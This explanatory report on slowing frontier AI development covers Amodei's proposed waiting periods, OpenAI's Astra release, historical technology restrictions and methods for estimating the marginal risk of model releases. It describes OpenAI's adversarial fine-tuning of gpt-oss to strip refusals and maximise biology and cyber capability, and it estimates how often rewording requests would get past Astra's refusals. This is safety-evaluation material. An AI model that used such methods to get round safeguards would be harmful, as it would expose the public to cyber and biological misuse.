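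Amodei (2026) went further in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law with two quite different conditions.

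The first is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would not stop the company from selling the model. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

The second is a government power to stop a release, or even a training run, that poses an unacceptable risk. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test leading models. An agency would also hold back models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called this combination close to a licence to train. Amodei had earlier also considered a cap on the computing power used for AI research, but now prefers thresholds because they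 reward a company for making its models safer.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | "Pacing the Frontier" | Amodei's November proposals | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any attempt to develop superintelligence | None | A much more capable model (for the wait), or unacceptable risk (for a block) | A "High" or "Critical" capability |
| Test | None | None | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties | OpenAI's evaluations and expert assessments |
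| Certifier | No named body | None | A government agency | OpenAI |
| Consequence | No development | None; the letter requests tools | No use in AI research during the wait, or no training or release | Stronger security and safeguards, and a pause in some work |
| End or review | When scientists and the public agree | None | After 60 to 90 days unless extended; a block ends when safety catches up | When OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |

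Only the waiting period has a fixed length. It also requires the least from the certifier, who has to decide whether a model is much more capable but not whether it is safe. Using the power to block requires judging safety, which is harder. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but expects that disputed judgement calls will be unavoidable, given the current science of risk assessment. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure that without resolving disputes about safety, although a cap would slow careful and careless companies alike.

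The letter has no trigger or consequence, so nobody could break it, and it shouldn't count as a commitment to slow down. Those omissions are acceptable in a request for tools, because a government that wants to slow AI development in a crisis will need ways of checking compliance that take time to build.

### The Astra case

Astra is the clearest recent case of a company applying its own condition to a product it wanted to sell.

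In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks. Astra had not taken part in the attack, and the pause came before any finding about its abilities.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it ran as an agent, including during training. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

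**18 August.** Some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

On 1 September, OpenAI told reporters that Astra would come out soon and was the first model meeting the Critical threshold that the company planned to release. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber capabilities. The group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and companies in OpenAI's vetted cyber programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

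In autumn, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. By October, members of the public were using it, and AFP reported that an engineer had used it to decipher a letter from 1809.

Astra met the trigger, at first because OpenAI could not rule out the capability and later outright, but the public still got the model within about two months. The framework allows this because meeting the trigger requires precautions, not a ban. As revised in April 2025, it required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders could test the model, but OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate and whether Astra had them.

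Under the September plan, everyone outside the small group would get a version that refuses most dangerous requests. Forlini reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten wordings of a request, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get through about 59% of the time. The restriction will end when OpenAI is confident that Astra has "the right calibration", but OpenAI gave no figure or date for this.

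The framework had some effect. Limiting the cybersecurity features had a cost, because OpenAI regards cybersecurity sales as an important source of revenue. It is harder to say how much the framework delayed the release, because OpenAI attributed the delay both to the pause after the Hugging Face attack and to extra time spent making the launch safe.

### How conditions fail

A restriction amounts to a ban if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. The Statement on Superintelligence comes close to setting such a condition, because it requires scientific consensus and public support but doesn't say who could declare that a consensus exists. If consensus means agreement from 90% of researchers in a survey, somebody has to choose the researchers, and about a tenth of them could block the project permanently by remaining sceptical. Public support is no easier to establish, because support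 for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll depended heavily on the alternative offered, so whoever wrote the question could decide the result. Producing the evidence that would persuade sceptics might also require building something close to superintelligence, which the prohibition forbids.

Many signatories would accept a ban that lasts decades. Lifland similarly wants nobody to build the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to do it safely, which is likely to take many years. This position is coherent, but its supporters have to justify the drawbacks of a long ban and can't reassure opponents that it is temporary. A ban meant to be temporary could name a panel of scientific academies to vote every two years on whether to keep it.

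A condition may not restrict a developer that certifies its own compliance, because the developer can also rewrite the condition. Under the first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 revision replaced that limit with a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

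Anthropic's voluntary steps have the same weakness. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will decide for itself whether it is ready then. It calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

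The delay still had practical results, as Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But the effect on AI progress was probably small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, although he thinks this is slightly too low. A 14-day wait after every new model would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a dangerous level, which would mean six 14-day waits, or 84 days in total.

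Embedded evaluators would make such promises easier to believe, and Anthropic has begun working with them. They can check whether the company waited 14 days and report it if it did not. But under the voluntary arrangement, they cannot make it wait longer.

The third failure comes from binding only one company when its rivals are close behind. Suppose a company leads the next one by *L* weeks and delays its work by *d* weeks. If the rival carries on as before, the capability arrives later by the smaller of *d* and *L*. With a four-week lead and a six-week delay, the rival gets there first and the capability arrives only four weeks later than it would have. The same is true of a year's delay. If both companies wait six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks later.

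Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all might prefer a slower race. The New Jersey towns and unions that hired lawyers faced the same kind of dilemma.

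The calculation does not account for rivals copying responsible practices, which Amodei argues they do because they compete for the same recruits. He calls this effect a "race to the top". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, the month of Amodei's first essay, and its leaders published their own call for shared limits on the same day as his second. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether either company's actions caused the other's. According to Parekh, OpenAI's essay proposed neither a waiting period nor enforcement.

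### Sacks's objections and Amodei's replies

David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump on AI, opposes any approval agency. In August 2026 he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American state driver-licensing offices known for long queues. Kahn reported his three main objections: that models would wait too long for approval, that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow (regulatory capture), and that China would not accept the same constraints. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture against the November plan (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

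Sacks prefers to leave safety to developers, who can slow down without asking anyone, and to discipline them through product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. However, a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. Companies could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that lawsuits alone won't ensure safety. One reason is that courts award damages after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could soon do hundreds of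 billions of dollars' worth of damage.

Queues would form if companies submitted models faster than evaluators could review them. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year, and each review takes a team of evaluators two months. Three teams can finish 18 of the 20 reviews, so the backlog grows by two every year. Four teams can finish 24, which is enough to keep up. Amodei has not answered this objection directly, but his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which limits the number of reviews. A trial year would show how long reviews take. The objection doesn't apply to the waiting period, since companies could sell their models in the meantime.

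Amodei replied to the concern about regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Anyone can check this by listing the companies above a bill's thresholds and comparing their compliance costs with their revenue. But an exemption for small companies doesn't help a large developer of open weights, such as Meta or Moonshot. A hosted model might pass the test because of filters on its owner's servers, while an equally capable open model fails. The rule would then favour closed companies such as Anthropic, even if nobody intended it to. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, but whether they do will depend on how the test is worded.

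Amodei partly agrees with Sacks about China, and cites the risk that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first as a reason not to pause altogether. But he argues that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. His argument depends on the length of the lead and the length of the delay. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If both are right, the United States can wait that long without losing its lead.

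The same numbers are a problem for Amodei's claim in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two months is far short of that, and a two-year delay would use up the whole lead. This is why Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to matter probably needs an agreement with China, while Amodei's November outline is mostly about domestic law.

Sacks also wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Data on queues, costs and leads won't settle that dispute, because someone could accept all of it and still fear a government agency or a few companies more than a dangerous model that many people have.

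## What earlier restrictions on technology achieved

Sacks and Amodei are arguing over an approval agency that does not exist yet. But governments have restricted other technologies, and four of those restrictions are old enough to judge: those on nuclear energy, encryption, two papers on bird flu, and GPS. One collapsed within months, while part of another has lasted more than half a century.

### Nuclear energy

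After the Second World War, the United States wanted to keep other countries from getting the atomic bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. The Act left that judgment to Congress, but set no deadline for it and no test for what counted as effective.

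The secrecy covered almost the whole field of atomic energy. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (such as plutonium or enriched uranium), or generating power from it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Commission also owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time.

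Congress did allow some access at home. It told the Commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, but never to give one applicant enough to build a bomb. Before licensing an industrial use, the Commission had to report on its likely effects and wait 90 days while Congress was in session. It also had to refuse or limit licences that might foster a monopoly, so legislators already worried about the concentration of power that Zuckerberg and Sacks warn of today.

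Secrecy soon failed against its main target, the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act, with help from spies inside the American project. The Act also cut off Britain and Canada, which had helped to develop the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. By then Congress had begun to relax the restrictions with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations.

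In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations that the American monopoly on atomic power had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without a universally accepted system of worldwide inspection.

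Congress rewrote the Act the following year. The new version still banned sharing until safeguards existed, as the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* shows, but added an exception. Under the current wording on govinfo, the US government's publications site, the president can authorise the Commission to share data on civilian reactors and other peaceful uses. The United States therefore began sharing nuclear technology without ever declaring that its original condition had been met.

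The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, offered access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on weapons. Under Article I, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those members to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. It also bars every member from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover the material. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The treaty is closer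 to the access framing, because members have a right to the technology and the restrictions apply to one use of it.

In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both without inspections, relying on a promise of peaceful use. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export rules.

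Nuclear weapons spread much less than many people had feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time, so he may have overstated the risk, and many countries had little reason to build a bomb while the United States protected them. But the controls on nuclear material did make it harder to build a bomb in secret, which the controls on knowledge had failed to do.

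### Encryption

According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the two Atomic Energy Acts were the first US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information, and for a long time the only ones. When academics began to publish important work on encryption in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted similar powers over their research. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the NSA failed to get them. A committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. The government controlled products instead, by classing encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence.

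The United States restricted exports of encryption to keep foreign communications readable. A State Department official argued in court papers that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to hide information vital to national security. Exporters had to name each final customer and often waited weeks or months for a licence. In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products faster if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A personal computer of the time could try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about a month. Trying all the 56-bit keys would have taken it roughly 5,500 years.

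The limit also weakened security inside the United States, where no law restricted the use of encryption. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a stronger version at home would have cost more and shown foreign customers that theirs was worse, so companies often sold the weak version to everyone. Diffie and Landau think that by then the government valued the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad.

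Publishing software was much easier than shipping a product. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did nothing to stop it.

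Daniel Bernstein, a PhD student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Under the rules of the time, exporting source code on a floppy disk required a licence, but exporting the same code on paper did not. Bernstein won in the district court. In 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, finding that the rules restrained speech before publication and gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no review by the courts.

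The case had less legal effect than its common reputation as a lasting victory for publishing code suggests. The court withdrew its 1999 opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did. A judge then ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The 1999 opinion also relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, which isn't true of a model's weights.

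The US government relaxed its limits on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It then allowed 56-bit exports for two years by companies that promised to add a way to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. The government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally that September, but customers already wanted 128 bits. From January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor in deciding what companies could export.

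Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created huge demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer for the government to control. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an open operating system after it left the United States. The military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not build strong security into products that they then couldn't export.

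Many web servers still supported the weak export encryption 15 years after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited it, FREAK and Logjam. The NSA's website was among those at risk. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick the browser and the server into using a weak key, then break it. Breaking a key for FREAK took about seven hours on rented computers and cost roughly $100.

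The government's controls on encryption worked for a long time by its own standard. Diffie and Landau, who criticised the controls, concluded that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, few people outside governments wanted encryption, so restricting it had few drawbacks. Once businesses needed it, the controls collapsed within a decade.

### The bird flu papers

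The H5N1 strain of bird flu can kill people but rarely spreads between them. In 2011 two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The research was dual-use. Health officials could learn from it what to look for in wild viruses, but it might also help somebody start a pandemic.

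The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in November 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data. Approved scientists and health officials would receive the full versions. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. It feared both bioterrorism and an accidental release, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reported.

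Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the redacted details or for delivering them. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the director of the National Institutes of Health told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Redaction also threatened a new international agreement on sharing flu viruses and data. In Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, the United States appeared to be withholding information that Indonesia needed.

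In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse of the research in the near term, partly because the mutant viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus might well be both, and that surveillance systems were not ready to use the data.

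The vote is weak evidence that open publication was the best policy. By then the board could choose only between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it at all, and several members still preferred controlled access. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the presentations to the board had favoured publication. The National Institutes of Health had paid for the research and managed the board, and many board members depended on it for grants. On the other hand, the researchers had made the important clarification that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets.

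Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, so the restriction delayed their details by about five and seven months, respectively. No known attack has used those details, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous it was to publish them.

Pauses on the research itself lasted longer. In January 2012 about 40 leading flu researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. From 2014 until December 2017, the US government suspended funding for similar work on flu and two other viruses. Governments could enforce a pause more easily than secrecy because the experiments needed grants and specialised laboratories. Pausing work at the funding stage also avoids the problem the board had in 2011, when Fouchier described his results at a conference before it saw the paper.

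### GPS

The American military built GPS to give its own forces accurate positions and everyone else only rough ones. Its designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), but it was much more accurate than that. The military therefore added errors by varying the satellites' clocks, and gave its own receivers a key to remove them. This was officially called selective availability, though Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) gives an earlier, plainer name, "accuracy denial".

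The Pentagon began degrading the GPS signal in March 1990 and stopped six months later to prepare for the Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained that many American troops were using commercial receivers they had bought or got from their families, and the errors would have misled them too. The degradation resumed in July 1991, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*.

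Civilians soon found a way round the degraded signal. In differential GPS, a station at a precisely known location compares that location with its GPS position, then broadcasts the error so that nearby receivers can correct for it. This gave positions accurate to between one and seven metres. The US Coast Guard was setting up such a network, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned another. Two government agencies were therefore spending money to remove errors that a third had added. Russia's own satellite system, GLONASS, did not degrade its civilian signal.

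In 1995 the National Research Council advised the government to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal immediately. Its committee reasoned that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also build or buy a differential system to correct the signal. Even with an error of 100 metres, an enemy could do serious damage, so the military would have to jam the signal in a war zone whether or not it was degraded. The committee therefore found that the marginal risk from accurate civilian signals was small.

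Degrading GPS signals gave the military more time to prepare. A 1996 policy, quoted by SpaceNews, promised to end the degradation within a decade and called for yearly reports to the president, starting in 2000, on whether to continue it. Clinton ended it after the first report (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). He cited the benefits to civilians, threat assessments that found minimal impact on national security, and a new ability to deny the signal in a single region. Some observers suspected he wanted to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. Diffie and Landau noted a similar motive for relaxing the encryption rules, since Gore needed support in Silicon Valley.

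Civilian GPS became more accurate as soon as Selective Availability ended. At a measuring station in Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within 45.0 metres of the centre on 1 May 2000 and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The area a user had to search therefore shrank by a factor of about 50. Drivers could tell which of two parallel roads they were on, and ambulance crews could tell which side of a motorway to drive to. Existing receivers improved without modification, according to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001).

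For several years the government could still have turned the GPS errors back on. In 2007 it decided to buy new satellites without the feature, partly because civilian users worried that the errors might return, according to the government page *Selective Availability*.

### What made restrictions hold

| | Nuclear energy | Encryption | Bird flu papers | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep other states from getting the bomb | Keep foreign messages readable | Prevent misuse of the methods | Deny enemies accurate positions |
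| What was withheld, and from whom | At first, technical data from all other states; later, weapons and uninspected material | Strong encryption, from foreign customers | Methods and data, from everyone except approved users | The accurate signal, from everyone except authorised military users |
| How long it held | Secrecy: three years against the Soviet Union; inspections: since 1970, with some failures | About forty years | Five to seven months | About nine years, with a way round it |
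| Who gained or lost | Fewer nuclear states, but early secrecy hurt allies and industry | Intelligence agencies gained; software companies and web users lost | Health officials waited for data; any security gain is unknown | Civilians lost accuracy; the military gained little |
| Why it ended or lasted | Secrets spread, but bomb material stayed scarce | The internet, open-source software and foreign competition | No system for controlled sharing | Differential GPS, civilian demand and regional jamming |

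Restrictions lasted longest when the technology depended on scarce materials. A nuclear bomb needs material that is hard to make, as Bostrom pointed out, and inspectors can measure how much of it a plant holds. Knowledge was much harder to contain. When *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, the US government sued to stop publication but dropped the case after a similar article appeared elsewhere.

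Restrictions also work better when there are few producers, as long as users can't get the same thing another way. Encryption was easy to control while a small number of companies made it mainly for governments. GPS had only one producer, but anyone could correct its errors from the ground. Restrictions also work better when use can be detected. Inspectors can check a reactor, but a GPS receiver only receives signals and gives no sign of who is using it.

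Training a leading AI model has some of the features that made nuclear controls last. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make, in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. This is why American export controls on AI concentrate on chips. But chips are harder to police than plutonium, because they have many ordinary uses and an inspector can't tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a dangerous model. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a limit that works one year may be too loose a few years later.

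Model weights are more like PGP, because copying them requires no scarce resources. Chip controls can limit how many copies of the largest models people run at once, but they can't stop a criminal group from renting enough chips for its own purposes.

A hosted model is more like GPS, because a single operator controls access. But that control has little effect once users can get the same capability elsewhere.

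The nuclear treaty also gave countries something in return for accepting limits, while the plan to redact the flu papers offered Indonesia very little. A government that wants other countries not to train the most powerful models will probably have to offer them access to the benefits, as Article IV of the treaty did.

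## Estimating the risk that a release adds

The National Research Council committee that advised the US government to stop degrading GPS compared what an enemy could do with and without the accurate signal, and found little difference. Developers and governments now make the same comparison for AI models when they estimate the marginal risk of a release.

For each threat, the calculation needs the probability of harm with the release (*p*), the probability without it (*q*) and the severity of the harm (*s*):

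*marginal risk = Σ (p − q) × s*

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the threats". A threat's contribution can be negative, because a release may help defenders more than attackers. The first *International AI Safety Report* allows for this by counting decreases in risk as well as increases.

The following numbers are invented. They cover the year after a company publishes a model's weights.

| Threat | Probability without release | Probability with release | Damage | Contribution |
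|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals shut down a hospital group's computers | 20% | 22% | $2 billion | +$40 million |
| Someone starts an outbreak of an engineered disease | 0.10% | 0.11% | $1 trillion | +$100 million |
| Fraudsters imitate voices on a large scale | 90% | 90% | $5 billion | 0 |
| Thieves steal data from small firms | 50% | 47% | $1 billion | −$30 million |
| Total | | | | +$110 million |

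Voice fraud causes the most expected damage, $4.5 billion a year, but adds nothing to the total added risk because the fraudsters already have the tools. Data theft becomes less likely because small firms use the model to repair their systems. Most of the total comes from a one-in-10,000 rise in the chance of an outbreak. If the release instead raised that chance to 0.20%, the total would be about $1 billion, and no existing test could distinguish the two cases.

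The result also depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without the release. Suppose the company would otherwise host the model, and hosting alone would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.104%. Publishing the weights instead then adds $60 million in expected harm from that threat, not $100 million. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months anyway, the added risk lasts only until then. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the British research centre GovAI, lists other possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's previous model.

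### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing whether open models make a particular kind of misuse worse. They adapted the steps from computer security and tried them on two threats:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, altered without consent |
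|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have long used automated tools | Older software already produced such images, over 100,000 of them through one Telegram bot |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
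| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Real incidents with clear harm |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models, with better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on ordinary laptops and phones |
| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will use them | People will go on misusing published models even if later ones are safer |
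| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The second and third steps stop an analyst from blaming a model for harm that would happen anyway, or that society can already prevent. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, and a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. The fifth step matters because an analyst who assumes that defenders won't react will overestimate the harm.

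Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. One study, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. The incomplete studies hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this didn't necessarily make them wrong.

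The gaps also did not show that open models were safe. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This is nearly right for very rare events. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 99.5% chance that five years will pass without one. For common harms such as fraud, a few quiet years would be much stronger evidence of safety.

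The US government reached a similar position in July 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open models, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that there is still no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict a release.

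The evidence has changed a lot since then. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. The "low" rating for software flaws is out of date, because it was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and nobody can take that for granted now. This evidence doesn't by itself show that open models now add a large risk.

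It is less clear whether evaluators have become more thorough. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline, but their source for this is from January 2025.

The six steps can't settle a release decision by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only threats somebody has already thought of.

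### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous somebody else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a determined attacker might, and tested the result. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of risk when users can remove the refusals.

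They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An attacker with that much to spend might be held back more by a lack of expertise in building models from scratch than by a lack of money.

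The team trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. It trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and released none of them. It left out a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the level that would cause concern.

The study examined whether a modified gpt-oss would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a reference point. The study also examined whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the open models people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

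| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point ahead | Above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Behind | Below the median expert (42%) | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
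| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Behind | Below a strong individual (36.4%) | Clearly ahead |
| Long questions about biological threats | Behind | Above the experts (20%) | No clear difference |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About level | No overall comparison | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points behind | No human baseline | No comparison |
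| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | No human baseline | No comparison |

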